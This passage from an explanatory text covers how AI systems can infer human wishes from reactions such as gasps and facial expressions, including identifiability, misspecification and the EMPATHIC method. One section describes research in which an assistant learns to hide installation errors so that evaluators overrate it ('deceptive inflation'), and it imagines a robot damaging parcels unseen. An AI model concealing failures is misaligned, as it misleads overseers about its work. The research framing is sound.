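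Infants can also learn about the world from other people's surprise. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2024) reports experiments with infants aged 12 to 18 months, who normally looked longer at an improbable outcome than at a probable one. Researchers take longer looking as a sign that an outcome violated the infant's expectations. After an adult had looked surprised, this difference shrank or reversed. The infants seem to have inferred from the adult's surprise that something unlikely had happened, and changed their expectations to match.

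### Surprise is not approval

Since surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, the robot has to compare what people expected with what they think they got.

Let v be how good or bad an onlooker thinks the outcome is, and let e be how good or bad she expected it to be. The difference v − e is the *prediction error*. It is positive when the outcome is better than she expected and negative when it is worse, and its size is how far off her expectation was. Houlihan and colleagues describe an earlier model that used the amount won, the prediction error, and the error's absolute value to predict how observers would rate lottery players' emotions.

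Here is how three people might experience the catch, again with invented numbers. The outcome is worth −100 if the suitcase hits the child and 0 if nothing bad happens. For simplicity, the example ignores how people feel about the arm passing close to her.

| Onlooker | Expected value (e) | Value of what she or he sees (v) | Prediction error (v − e) | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who thinks the suitcase has an 80% chance of hitting the child | −80 | 0 | +80 | 80 |
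| The man behind the pillar, who thinks the arm is malfunctioning | 0 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| A regular who thinks there is only a 2% chance that the robot will miss | −2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

If people gasp louder when the error is larger, the regular will hardly react, while the woman and the man will gasp equally loudly even though she is relieved and he is horrified.

A robot that treated each gasp as a reward would therefore stop getting rewards as people came to trust it, and might stop catching suitcases. The regular's reaction would be a better sign of what she wants if the robot missed a suitcase. Her expected value was −2 and the outcome would be −100, so she would gasp loudly.

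A gasp at a success can be unflattering. In *When Success Is Surprising* (Asaba, Wu and colleagues, 2025), participants read about two students who did equally well or equally badly on a task, while their teacher was surprised by only one of them. Asked which student was better, adults and children aged six to eight tended to choose the one who had not surprised the teacher when both succeeded, and the one who had when both failed. By the same reasoning, people who gasp when the robot catches a suitcase may have expected the robot to drop it.

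In Wu and colleagues' experiments, however, people made little use of surprise to infer beliefs when it appeared together with a happy or unhappy expression, even though they could recognize the surprise. The researchers suggest that participants may have taken it to mean that Grace felt more strongly, without considering what she had expected. When a purely surprised face followed a happy or unhappy one, participants could usually infer her belief. But they also thought Grace might look surprised by John's death even if she had expected it, so a surprised face does not always show that someone's expectation was wrong.

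### People judge what they think happened

The man behind the pillar reacted to a malfunction that never happened, but the robot can still learn from him if it knows what he thought he saw.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating a person's feedback as a response to what they believed had happened. In an early experiment they mention, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators watching on video thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. With an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs, the software could have inferred that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

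Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a set of features, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser extent. The true value of the robot's behaviour is

G = Σ λᵢRᵢ

where λᵢ is how much of feature i was present and Rᵢ is how much the person likes or dislikes it. But the person's feedback reflects

G_believed = Σ εᵢRᵢ

where εᵢ is how much of the feature she *believes* was present. The wishes, Rᵢ, are the same in both formulas. The table applies them to the man behind the pillar, with invented numbers.

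| Feature | How much he likes it (R) | What happened (λ) | What he believes happened (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot protects a child | +100 | 1 | 0 |
| The arm passes close to a child | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot is out of control | −80 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total value** | | **+95** | **−85** |

If the robot assigns −85 to what it really did, it will wrongly conclude that he hates it when robots protect children. It will correctly learn that he dislikes robots lunging at children for no reason if it assigns −85 to what he thinks it did. This conclusion is compatible with the approval of the woman beside him.

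To do this, the robot needs to estimate what each person saw. It might be able to work out from its map of the station that the pillar blocked the man's view of the trolley, which could greatly change what it concludes from his scowl. Suppose it starts with a 60% probability that he would approve of such a catch if he knew the facts. If he had a clear view, he might have a 5% chance of scowling if he approved of such catches and a 60% chance if he didn't. His scowl would then lower the probability that he approves to 11%. If he saw only the arm, he would probably scowl either way, with probabilities of perhaps 70% and 80%, and his scowl would lower the probability only to 57%.

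### When hiding a failure looks like success

False beliefs become a bigger problem when an AI system learns from the feedback, because it may learn to cause them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, software infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the people see only part of what the system did.

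In one example, an AI assistant has to install two programs, and the evaluator sees only a log of the results. If the second installation fails, an error message normally appears in the log, but the assistant can use a command that hides such messages. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

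An example with invented numbers shows why an assistant can benefit from hiding an error. The evaluator values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5, and a failure with a hidden error at −6, because it will be harder for her to fix. When the log shows nothing about the installation, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation. She therefore values such a log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. This is much better for the assistant than the −5 for a visible error, although a hidden failure is actually worse for her.

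Lang and colleagues use a standard formula for how often an evaluator would prefer one log to another:

P(she prefers log 1 to log 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

V₁ and V₂ are the values she expects, given what she believes each log means, and β measures how consistently she chooses the log with the higher value. If β is 1, she prefers the silent log to the visible error about 99% of the time. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command, so the command doesn't affect the assistant's score in that case. When the installation fails, the command improves the score. With these numbers, hiding errors would stop improving the score only if she thought that more than 83% of silent logs concealed a failure.

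The researchers call this *deceptive inflation*. The system makes people overestimate its performance by more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, so it gets a better score. The definition does not require the system to intend to deceive anyone.

Evaluators who are too suspicious can cause the opposite mistake. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, unless the assistant prints a long report. The evaluator dislikes reading these reports, but if she often takes no output to mean that the assistant skipped the job, it will learn to print them anyway. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it.

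They prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are hard to avoid when the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If training favours behaviour that looks best to her but isn't, and the behaviour that is really best doesn't look best to her, the trained system must show one or both of these problems.

A delivery robot trained on the crowd's reactions would face similar incentives. If it damaged parcels where nobody could see, people would keep smiling at it. If people gasped whenever it moved near a child without an obvious reason, it might learn to make every rescue conspicuous, even when a quiet nudge would protect the child better.

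### Taking people's beliefs into account

If the learning software has information about what evaluators believe when they see each log, it can take those beliefs into account when inferring their wishes. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of them. Software that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the software still hid errors, because the feedback and the evaluator's beliefs together did not fully determine what she wanted.

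The simulation gave the software the evaluator's exact beliefs, which it would have to estimate with real people. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in these estimates cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the feedback would be enough to determine those values if the beliefs were known exactly. They also suggest letting people question the system about what it did, or having them check some of its behaviour in full. In a station, staff could occasionally review the robot's own video instead of relying on what the crowd saw.

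Lang and Forré's later work makes the task somewhat more realistic. A person in the concourse doesn't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events, but she may well have a view on whether the robot was out of control. The robot would not need exactly the same features as she does, as long as its own could represent her wishes and feedback. Lang and Forré suggest that *foundation models*, large AI models trained on broad collections of data, might provide suitable features. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, so how well it would work with real people is still unknown.

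### Can language models make these inferences?

A language model might also help the robot by estimating how people with particular wishes and beliefs would react. Otherwise, someone would have to collect ratings for every kind of event in the station, as Wu and colleagues did for Grace.

*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) tested whether models could infer from short scenarios which of six emotions a person would most likely feel: anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret or relief. The models tended to rely on simple associations, such as linking anger with unfairness regardless of the context. A robot using such a model might take the father's anger as a complaint about unfair treatment, when he was angry because he thought the arm would hit his daughter.

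*CAREBench* (2026) tests six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on how people appraise events as well as on what they feel. It also tests whether the models can reproduce the range of appraisals that different people give and identify which kinds of appraisal people are most likely to disagree on. To apply Bayes' rule, a robot needs to estimate how often people with the same wishes would react differently, so a model that could predict only the most common reaction would not be enough.

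Neither test directly measures whether a model can infer what a person wanted from their reaction. A suitable test could pair the same outcome with different reactions, as Wu and colleagues did with Grace, and ask models to infer both wishes and beliefs. It would also need cases where people had seen only part of the event. Otherwise a model could score well by assuming that everyone who scowls at the catch wanted the robot to leave the suitcase alone.

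## Why more observation may not settle what people want

More recordings would improve many of the robot's estimates, such as how often relieved people clap. But some questions about what people want would stay open no matter how long the robot recorded people in the station, because different answers predict exactly the same recordings.

The prediction error, v − e, measures how much better or worse an outcome is than a person expected. Suppose people want children to be safe, and they gasp when things go much worse than expected, with an error below −50. Now suppose they have the opposite wishes, and gasp when things go much better than expected, with an error above +50. Reversing their wishes changes the sign of both v and e, so the error changes sign too: (−v) − (−e) = −(v − e).

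| Event | Error if people want children safe | Error if their wishes are reversed | Prediction in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suitcase hits the child, though people thought it would miss | −90 | +90 | Gasp |
| The robot catches a suitcase that people thought would hit her | +80 | −80 | No gasp |
| The parcel arrives slightly late | −1 | +1 | No gasp |

The predictions match for every other event as well. But a robot that believed the reversed explanation would try to make suitcases hit children.

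*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Gasps alone do not identify people's wishes here, because each gasp is equally likely under both explanations. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them therefore stay the same no matter how many gasps the robot hears. Having too little data is a different problem, which more observation can solve. If a gasp were just 10% more likely under one explanation, about fifty independent gasps would favour it by 100 to 1.

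Even if the robot knew exactly what makes people gasp, it might still be unable to tell the two sets of wishes apart. If people gasp at any big surprise, good or bad, their reaction depends only on the size of the surprise, which is the same for both sets.

The reversed explanation is far-fetched, but milder versions are plausible. People may gasp when the arm passes close to a child because they mind it (a reward of −5 in the first section). Or they may not mind it (a reward of 0) and gasp because sudden movements startle them. If both explanations predict the same gasps, the robot can't learn from more gasps whether to catch the next suitcase or roll into its path.

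### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Researchers first studied this problem by looking at people's choices. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that a person always acts optimally and that the observer knows this. Even so, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that gives 0 to everything always fits, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggest preferring reward functions that make the observed behaviour much better than the alternatives, which is a reasonable way to choose, although other reward functions also fit the data.

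*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that when people usually, but not always, choose the better option, their choices depend only on the differences in value between options. Suppose a traveller gets 10 extra points for entering a waiting room and loses 10 for leaving it. If she always has to leave in the end, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, every route has the same total as before, so her movements can't reveal whether those points exist. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no method based on behaviour alone can separate reward functions that differ in this way, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings.

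Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching people pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or when they give different weight to the future. For example, if the station began letting travellers stay in the waiting room overnight, the extra points would give some of them a reason to stay.

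Gasps leave slightly different things undetermined. If gasps depend on prediction errors, a person who wants nothing never gasps, so a single gasp rules out the reward function that is 0 everywhere. Doubling both every reward and the threshold for gasping would leave the gasps unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because doubling the rewards doesn't change which action is best. However, all these results assume that the observer knows how wishes lead to behaviour, and the reversed explanation remains possible when the observer doesn't know this.

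### Separating wishes from the way people act on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into actions and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases.

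Even if an observer knows what a person would do in every environment, any reward function fits her behaviour, because some planner will always turn it into that behaviour. For example, if a planner p and a reward function R fit, so do −p and −R, where −p flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do with the result. Watching her in new environments doesn't help, because the observer already knows what she would do in them.

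Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats everything he could plausibly hold except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite wishes. She may want to win the money and think, based on the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens.

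A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. The reversed pair needs only a short extra instruction to add the minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Some absurd pairs are simpler still, or at least close to the simplest possible. Applied to gasps, they would be:

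- People have no wishes, and they gasp when they gasp.
- People want whatever makes them gasp, and gasp when they get it.
- People hate whatever makes them gasp, and gasp when they get it.

A programmer who scores every gasp as +1 or −1 has in effect chosen one of the last two.

These pairs are short because a program can build them directly from a record of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation would be longer. They point out that it would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. But the reversed pair, which is the more worrying one for a robot, doesn't depend on the unproven claim.

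The argument applies to reactions as well as choices, because it requires only a rule that turns wishes into behaviour, and a reaction model is such a rule.

### Treating feedback as a choice

In practice, researchers usually assume a rule. The most common is the *Boltzmann model*, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. If r(c) is the reward from option c, the probability that someone chooses it is

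P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum covers all the options and β measures how consistently people choose the better ones. With two options, this becomes the formula that Lang and colleagues used for an evaluator comparing two logs.

Suppose a staff member is steering the robot by remote control and can either catch a suitcase or roll into its path. If she minds the close pass, catching is worth −5 and rolling −1, so with β = 0.5 she chooses to roll with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 4)), or 88%. If she doesn't mind it, catching is worth 0 and rolling is still worth −1, so she chooses to roll 38% of the time. Seeing her choose to roll therefore multiplies the odds that she minds by about 2.3.

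The formula depends only on β multiplied by reward, so halving every reward and doubling β leaves her predicted choices unchanged. So does reversing the sign of both. The model excludes reversed wishes only because its designers require β to be positive, which assumes that people choose what they want more often than what they don't.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use this model for many kinds of feedback in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The designer has to specify which options the person had, including any nobody mentioned, and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

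| Feedback | Options | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
| An instruction, such as "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person might have given | For this one, any route that avoids the rug |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
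| A carpet with no footprints | Every state people could have left the room in | For this one, people having walked around the carpet |

A robot can learn more from an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the robot learn from the kind of feedback a person chooses. If someone switches the robot off when they could have corrected its path, they presumably thought a correction wasn't enough.

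The robot can't see which options people think they have, so it can easily be wrong about them. If passengers leave it running, it might conclude that they chose not to switch it off, when they didn't know it had an off switch.

### Is a gasp a choice?

An involuntary gasp is a poor fit for Jeon and colleagues' approach, which they do not claim fits every kind of feedback. The options would presumably be gasping and staying silent, but people who gasp haven't compared the two, and gasping doesn't get them one robot behaviour instead of another.

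The people who walked around the carpet weren't trying to teach a robot either, but they chose their route and had a reason to avoid the carpet. So feedback can be unintentional and still come from a choice. A father who pulls his daughter away from the arm is choosing to move her farther from it. Some reactions are partly chosen, since people can stifle a laugh or exaggerate a gasp to amuse a friend.

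A programmer could still fit the Boltzmann formula to gasps, because the formula can reproduce any probability of gasping between 0 and 1. But the recovered "reward" would only measure how strongly an event makes people gasp. People plausibly tend to choose what they want, which settles the sign of β for choices. We have no similar reason to think that people tend to gasp at what they want, or at what they don't want, so the robot would need other evidence to find out.

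The row for praise and punishment may be more useful for reactions. Experiments have found that people praise or punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the probability of praise is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(v − e)))

so praise becomes more likely as the prediction error rises. A similar formula might describe whether a surprised crowd cheers or groans. There, β would measure how strongly the sound depends on the prediction error, not how rational people are, and researchers would have to estimate it from crowds whose wishes they already knew.

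### When the model of people is wrong

In a post for the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano argues that modelling people's mistakes is the main difficulty in inferring their goals. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any series of observations. He thinks this problem is wide open.

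A more accurate model of people's behaviour doesn't settle what they want. A system that predicts people perfectly can imitate them, but to do better than they do, it has to identify which of their actions are mistakes. Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about mistakes work in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city. Similarly, a robot could predict every gasp in the station and still be unable to determine whether it should repeat the catch.

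If the robot's model of people's reactions is wrong, more data can make its conclusions worse. Suppose the robot assumes that people gasp at 60% of its close passes if they mind them, and at 5% if they don't. In fact they don't mind, but the sudden movement startles them into gasping 35% of the time. After 20 separate passes with 7 gasps, the robot's odds that they mind have risen by a factor of about 470. After 100 passes with 35 gasps, the factor is over ten trillion. The robot becomes almost certain of something false because its model leaves out the startle.

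Researchers call this kind of error *misspecification*. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied it mathematically in several papers, including *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which is about how much such errors affect the inferred rewards.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect using simulated people, because nobody knows real people's true reward functions and so inferences about them cannot be checked. Some of the simulated people were too optimistic, for example, and others thought only a few steps ahead. When the learning software used the Boltzmann model, which treats such mistakes as random noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

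But when the software had the right model, most kinds of irrationality could make people easier to learn from than perfect rationality. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars no matter how much she valued speed. A driver who planned only a short way ahead and cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, so her behaviour revealed what she wanted. The table shows the geometric average of the probability the software gave to the correct reward function, calculated from the published scores. Guessing among the four candidates would give 25%.

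| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Probability on the correct reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Ordinary inconsistency can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, whether it is slightly better or far better. Someone who follows the Boltzmann model makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, so how often she makes them shows how strongly she prefers the better option.

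An imperfect model of people can still help. In many of the simulations, software given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than software using the Boltzmann model. A robot may therefore benefit from being told that people startle, even without being told exactly how often. But most of the simulated worlds were small and artificial, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model of it.

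### Extra assumptions and other kinds of evidence

People infer each other's wishes every day and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which wishes are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. One example is that hardly anyone wants a suitcase to hit a child. This assumption rules out the reversed explanation, but it doesn't settle whether people mind the close pass.

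Simplicity can also help once researchers have assumed a link between wishes and behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a standard model of choice, then favours reward functions with a simple structure. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which concerns inferring the link and the wishes together.

Other kinds of evidence can help too, if the robot knows how to interpret at least one of them. If every link between wishes and behaviour could be reversed, applause, words and footsteps would fit the reversed explanation as well as gasps do. But suppose the robot can safely assume that parents pull their children away from things they consider dangerous. It could then check whether people gasp more at passes that make parents do this, and use the result to interpret gasps when no parent is nearby. The kinds of evidence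 should also be prone to different errors. A father behind the pillar might gasp and pull his daughter away because of the same false belief, so his two reactions wouldn't be independent evidence.

Several studies from 2026 examine which additions help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) is about people choosing between pairs of options. It allows for a default, which is a tendency to pick one option regardless of its merits, and for how much attention people pay:

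log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

If people choose A 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and at least three explanations fit that result. People may be paying full attention (1) and like A better by 1 point, with no default. They may be paying full attention and like *B* better by 1 point, with a default of 2 towards A. Or they may be paying no attention and following a default of 1 towards A, in which case their choices reveal nothing about what they like. The paper proves that choices alone can't separate these explanations, and that a bigger model, more passive data or a Bayesian prior won't solve the problem without further restrictions. A startle reflex creates much the same problem for gasps as a default does for choices.

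*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that an observer may be unable to detect a person's bias from behaviour alone, because a biased person in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased person in an environment with differently scaled rewards. It proposes intervening instead of only watching. The delivery robot could try this by swinging its arm just as fast with no child nearby. If people gasped as often as before, it would become more likely that the movement had startled them.

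*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves the problem completely, at least within its model, by adding a second kind of question. The model describes people's opinions of an AI system's answer by an average and a spread. Comparisons between answers cannot identify these, because doubling every average and every spread predicts the same comparisons. The second kind of question asks whether each answer passes two fixed standards. Suppose the standards are 0 and 1. An answer with an average of 1 and a spread of 1 passes them 84% and 50% of the time. An answer with an average of 2 and a spread of 2 passes them 84% and 69% of the time, so the pass rate for the higher standard distinguishes the two cases.

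### Knowing enough to choose well

A robot may not need to identify people's wishes exactly. Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their method can perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is trying to maximize it.

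Inferring what people want from what they do can work on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. But travellers show which routes they prefer by taking them, whereas nobody in the concourse has shown the robot how to stop a suitcase.

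Aiming only for good behaviour still requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if every reward function is possible, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also aims only to preserve how the players would behave, not to find the exact reward. It finds that even this can be impossible if the observer sees the players use only one fixed pair of strategies.

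With reasonable assumptions, though, the robot's decision can be much easier than the full inference. Suppose the designers rule out reversed wishes, and the robot is unsure only whether people mind the close pass. Catching the suitcase beats standing by either way, so the uncertainty matters only if the robot could also roll into the suitcase's path. If p is the probability that people mind, catching has an expected value of −5p and rolling has a value of −1, so rolling is better whenever p is above 20%. A robot that thinks people are equally likely to mind or to be only startled should roll, even if it could never learn which was true from any number of gasps.

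## Training robots on reactions not meant as teaching

To tell from gasps whether people minded the close pass, the delivery robot needs to know how people usually react when they mind. Researchers can measure this in people whose wishes they already know, then try using those measurements to interpret strangers' reactions.

This approach grew out of research that avoided the problem, because people deliberately told a program what they thought of it.

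### Two ways to read a button press

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) traces this research back to Cobot, a program in an online text-based world. Users could type commands to reward or punish Cobot, and it learned from this feedback when to take actions such as proposing a topic of conversation.

TAMER is Knox and Stone's method, whose rule for dividing credit among recent actions came up earlier. The program treats its trainer's feedback as a judgment of the action itself. It learns to predict the feedback the trainer would give each action in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

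COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats feedback as a comparison with what the program usually does. As Li and colleagues explain, it assumes that people praise a good action warmly at first, and less and less as the program comes to choose it reliably. The feedback then measures the action's *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average value of the actions the program would take in s under its current policy.

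The same praise can teach a robot different things. Suppose a trainer thinks standing by while a suitcase falls is worth 0, sounding a warning 4 and catching the suitcase 10, and she gives feedback the way COACH assumes.

| The robot's current habits | Average value | Feedback for a warning | Feedback for a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 10% of the time, warns 25%, otherwise stands by | 2 | +2 | +8 |
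| Catches 90% of the time, otherwise stands by | 9 | −5 | +1 |

By the second row, the trainer's praise for a catch has fallen from +8 to +1, although she values catches as much as ever. COACH responds to the +1 by making the robot slightly more likely to catch, whereas TAMER treats it as the value of a catch, so its prediction for catching gradually falls. Once that prediction drops below the 2 it learned earlier for warnings, the robot starts sounding warnings instead. It goes back to catching only after the trainer has disapproved of a few warnings.

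If she had scored each action independently of the robot's other behavior, TAMER would model her scores correctly. COACH would then make the robot more likely to sound a warning each time she gave a warning +4, even after the robot had learned to catch.

The advantage is a kind of prediction error, v − e, where the expectation, e, is based on the robot's usual performance. Unintended reactions may often fit this reading better, since regulars who expect a catch stop gasping at it. But the expectations of the people in the concourse may have little to do with what the robot usually does, particularly if they have never seen it before.

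### Using faces instead of buttons

Trainers tend to press feedback buttons often at first and rarely later, which is one reason researchers turned to facial expressions. In an early attempt by Broekens, a computer recognized a person's expressions with the help of nine stickers on the face. The system converted each expression into a fixed number and added that number to a simulated robot's ordinary reward, and the robot learned faster.

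Veeriah and colleagues' "face valuing" program (2016) learned to predict future reward from a person's facial features. In a task that involved choosing how to grip objects, it adapted quickly when the person's preferences changed and required less explicit feedback. However, the researchers tested it with a single, well-trained user. Cui and colleagues point out that its choice of action depended only on the user's face, not on the state of the task.

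Li and colleagues collected far more data, from 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors trained a program to play a version of the video game Super Mario by pressing keys to give positive or negative feedback, while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some of them that their expressions would also train the program, but only the key presses did. Some visitors also saw how their program was doing compared with other people's.

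Using data from 498 of these people, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a trainer's face whether the feedback was positive or negative. The network was more accurate for people who had been told that their expressions counted, because they tended to exaggerate their expressions. Competition also made people more expressive. In a simulation, a program could learn the game from the predicted feedback alone.

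These expressions still differ from the crowd's gasp. The people whose faces were easiest to read believed they were teaching with them. The network also learned from moments when people were pressing a key, so it did not have to detect whether an expression was a judgment of the program.

### Paying people to want something

Cui and colleagues wanted robots to learn from people nobody had asked to teach or react. They write the problem as a list of eight components, ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩.

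- S and A are the possible states of the world and the actions available to the robot.
- T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and d₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
- Rᴴ is the person's hidden reward function, and γ is the usual discount on later rewards.
- Xᴴ contains everything the robot might observe of the person, such as frames of video.
- Ξ is the reaction model, which gives the probability of each observation.

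The robot has to infer both Rᴴ and Ξ, so a reversed pair of wishes and reactions can fit the data as well as the true pair. The EMPATHIC method deals with this by choosing Rᴴ in advance. In its first stage, researchers give people a reason to want a program to succeed at a task with known rewards. They record people's reactions and train a network to infer the rewards from those reactions. In the second stage, the robot uses the network to infer unknown rewards from people's reactions.

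In the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a game called Robotaxi, in which a small bus drove around an eight-by-eight grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions. They then gained or lost $1 for every point, so they had a financial interest in how well the bus did.

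The researchers made the bus drive badly on purpose. It headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random, and sometimes changed its target on the way, which they hoped would provoke more reactions. They told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. They also let participants choose their own bus, thinking this might make them care more, though the choice affected only its appearance.

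### Could people read these faces?

The six researchers tried the task themselves before relying on a network. Each watched one shortened session from every participant, with coloured shapes replacing the passengers, roadblocks and cars. They had to use the participant's reactions to rank the three kinds of object by reward.

They scored each ranking with *Kendall's τ*, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order,

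τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A perfect match gives a τ of 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and guessing averages 0. Three objects make three pairs, so someone who ranks roadblocks above passengers but puts cars last gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a τ of 1/3.

The researchers' average τ was 0.209, which means they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best researcher averaged 0.569, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one to do clearly better than chance. Another averaged −0.176, slightly worse than guessing. So the faces contained usable information, but most of the researchers could extract very little of it, even though they had designed the game.

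Two of the researchers then labelled the gestures in the videos without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, usually about a second and a half later. Smiles were common but had no strong link with either. Several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval, which would have been a mistake here. Even the informative gestures didn't clearly separate a loss of $1 from a loss of $5.

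### From a face to a ranking of rewards

The EMPATHIC network uses measurements that face-tracking software makes 30 times a second, including action units and head position. To detect nods and head shakes, the system subtracts the head's recent average position and measures how quickly the remainder moves back and forth. It then merges neighbouring frames into longer slices, keeping the highest value of each measurement. The best version of the network used the slice in which an event happened and the twelve after it, so it had to wait briefly before judging the event.

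The network's main output is a probability for each of the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5. Training adjusts it to reduce this loss:

L = −y · log softmax(z) − λ₁ y_bin · log softmax(z_bin) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖₂

The first term penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the correct reward, where y marks that reward and z contains the network's scores. The second term does the same for whether the reward was positive or negative, so confusing +6 with −5 adds a larger penalty than confusing −1 with −5. The third term measures how far the network's description of the person's gestures, o, is from the researchers' labels, a. It trains the network to detect nods and frowns, which helps when there are only 17 people to learn from. In the best version, λ₁ was 2 and λ₂ was 1.

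One face is weak evidence, so the system combines many of them. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to three kinds of object. If m is one of these assignments, x is the reaction and q is the event, the system updates its belief with

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, the bus hits a red object and the network reads the observer's face as 60% likely to mean +6, 25% likely to mean −1 and 15% likely to mean −5. Then it hits a blue object, and the figures are 20%, 30% and 50%. If all six assignments started out equally likely, their probabilities are now:

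| Red | Blue | Green | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.300 | 41% |
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.180 | 25% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | 17% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050 | 7% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 | 6% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.030 | 4% |

The bus would now head for red objects, which is the best choice under the most likely assignment of rewards. It has also learned something about green objects without hitting one, because each reward belongs to exactly one kind of object.

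### Three tests of EMPATHIC

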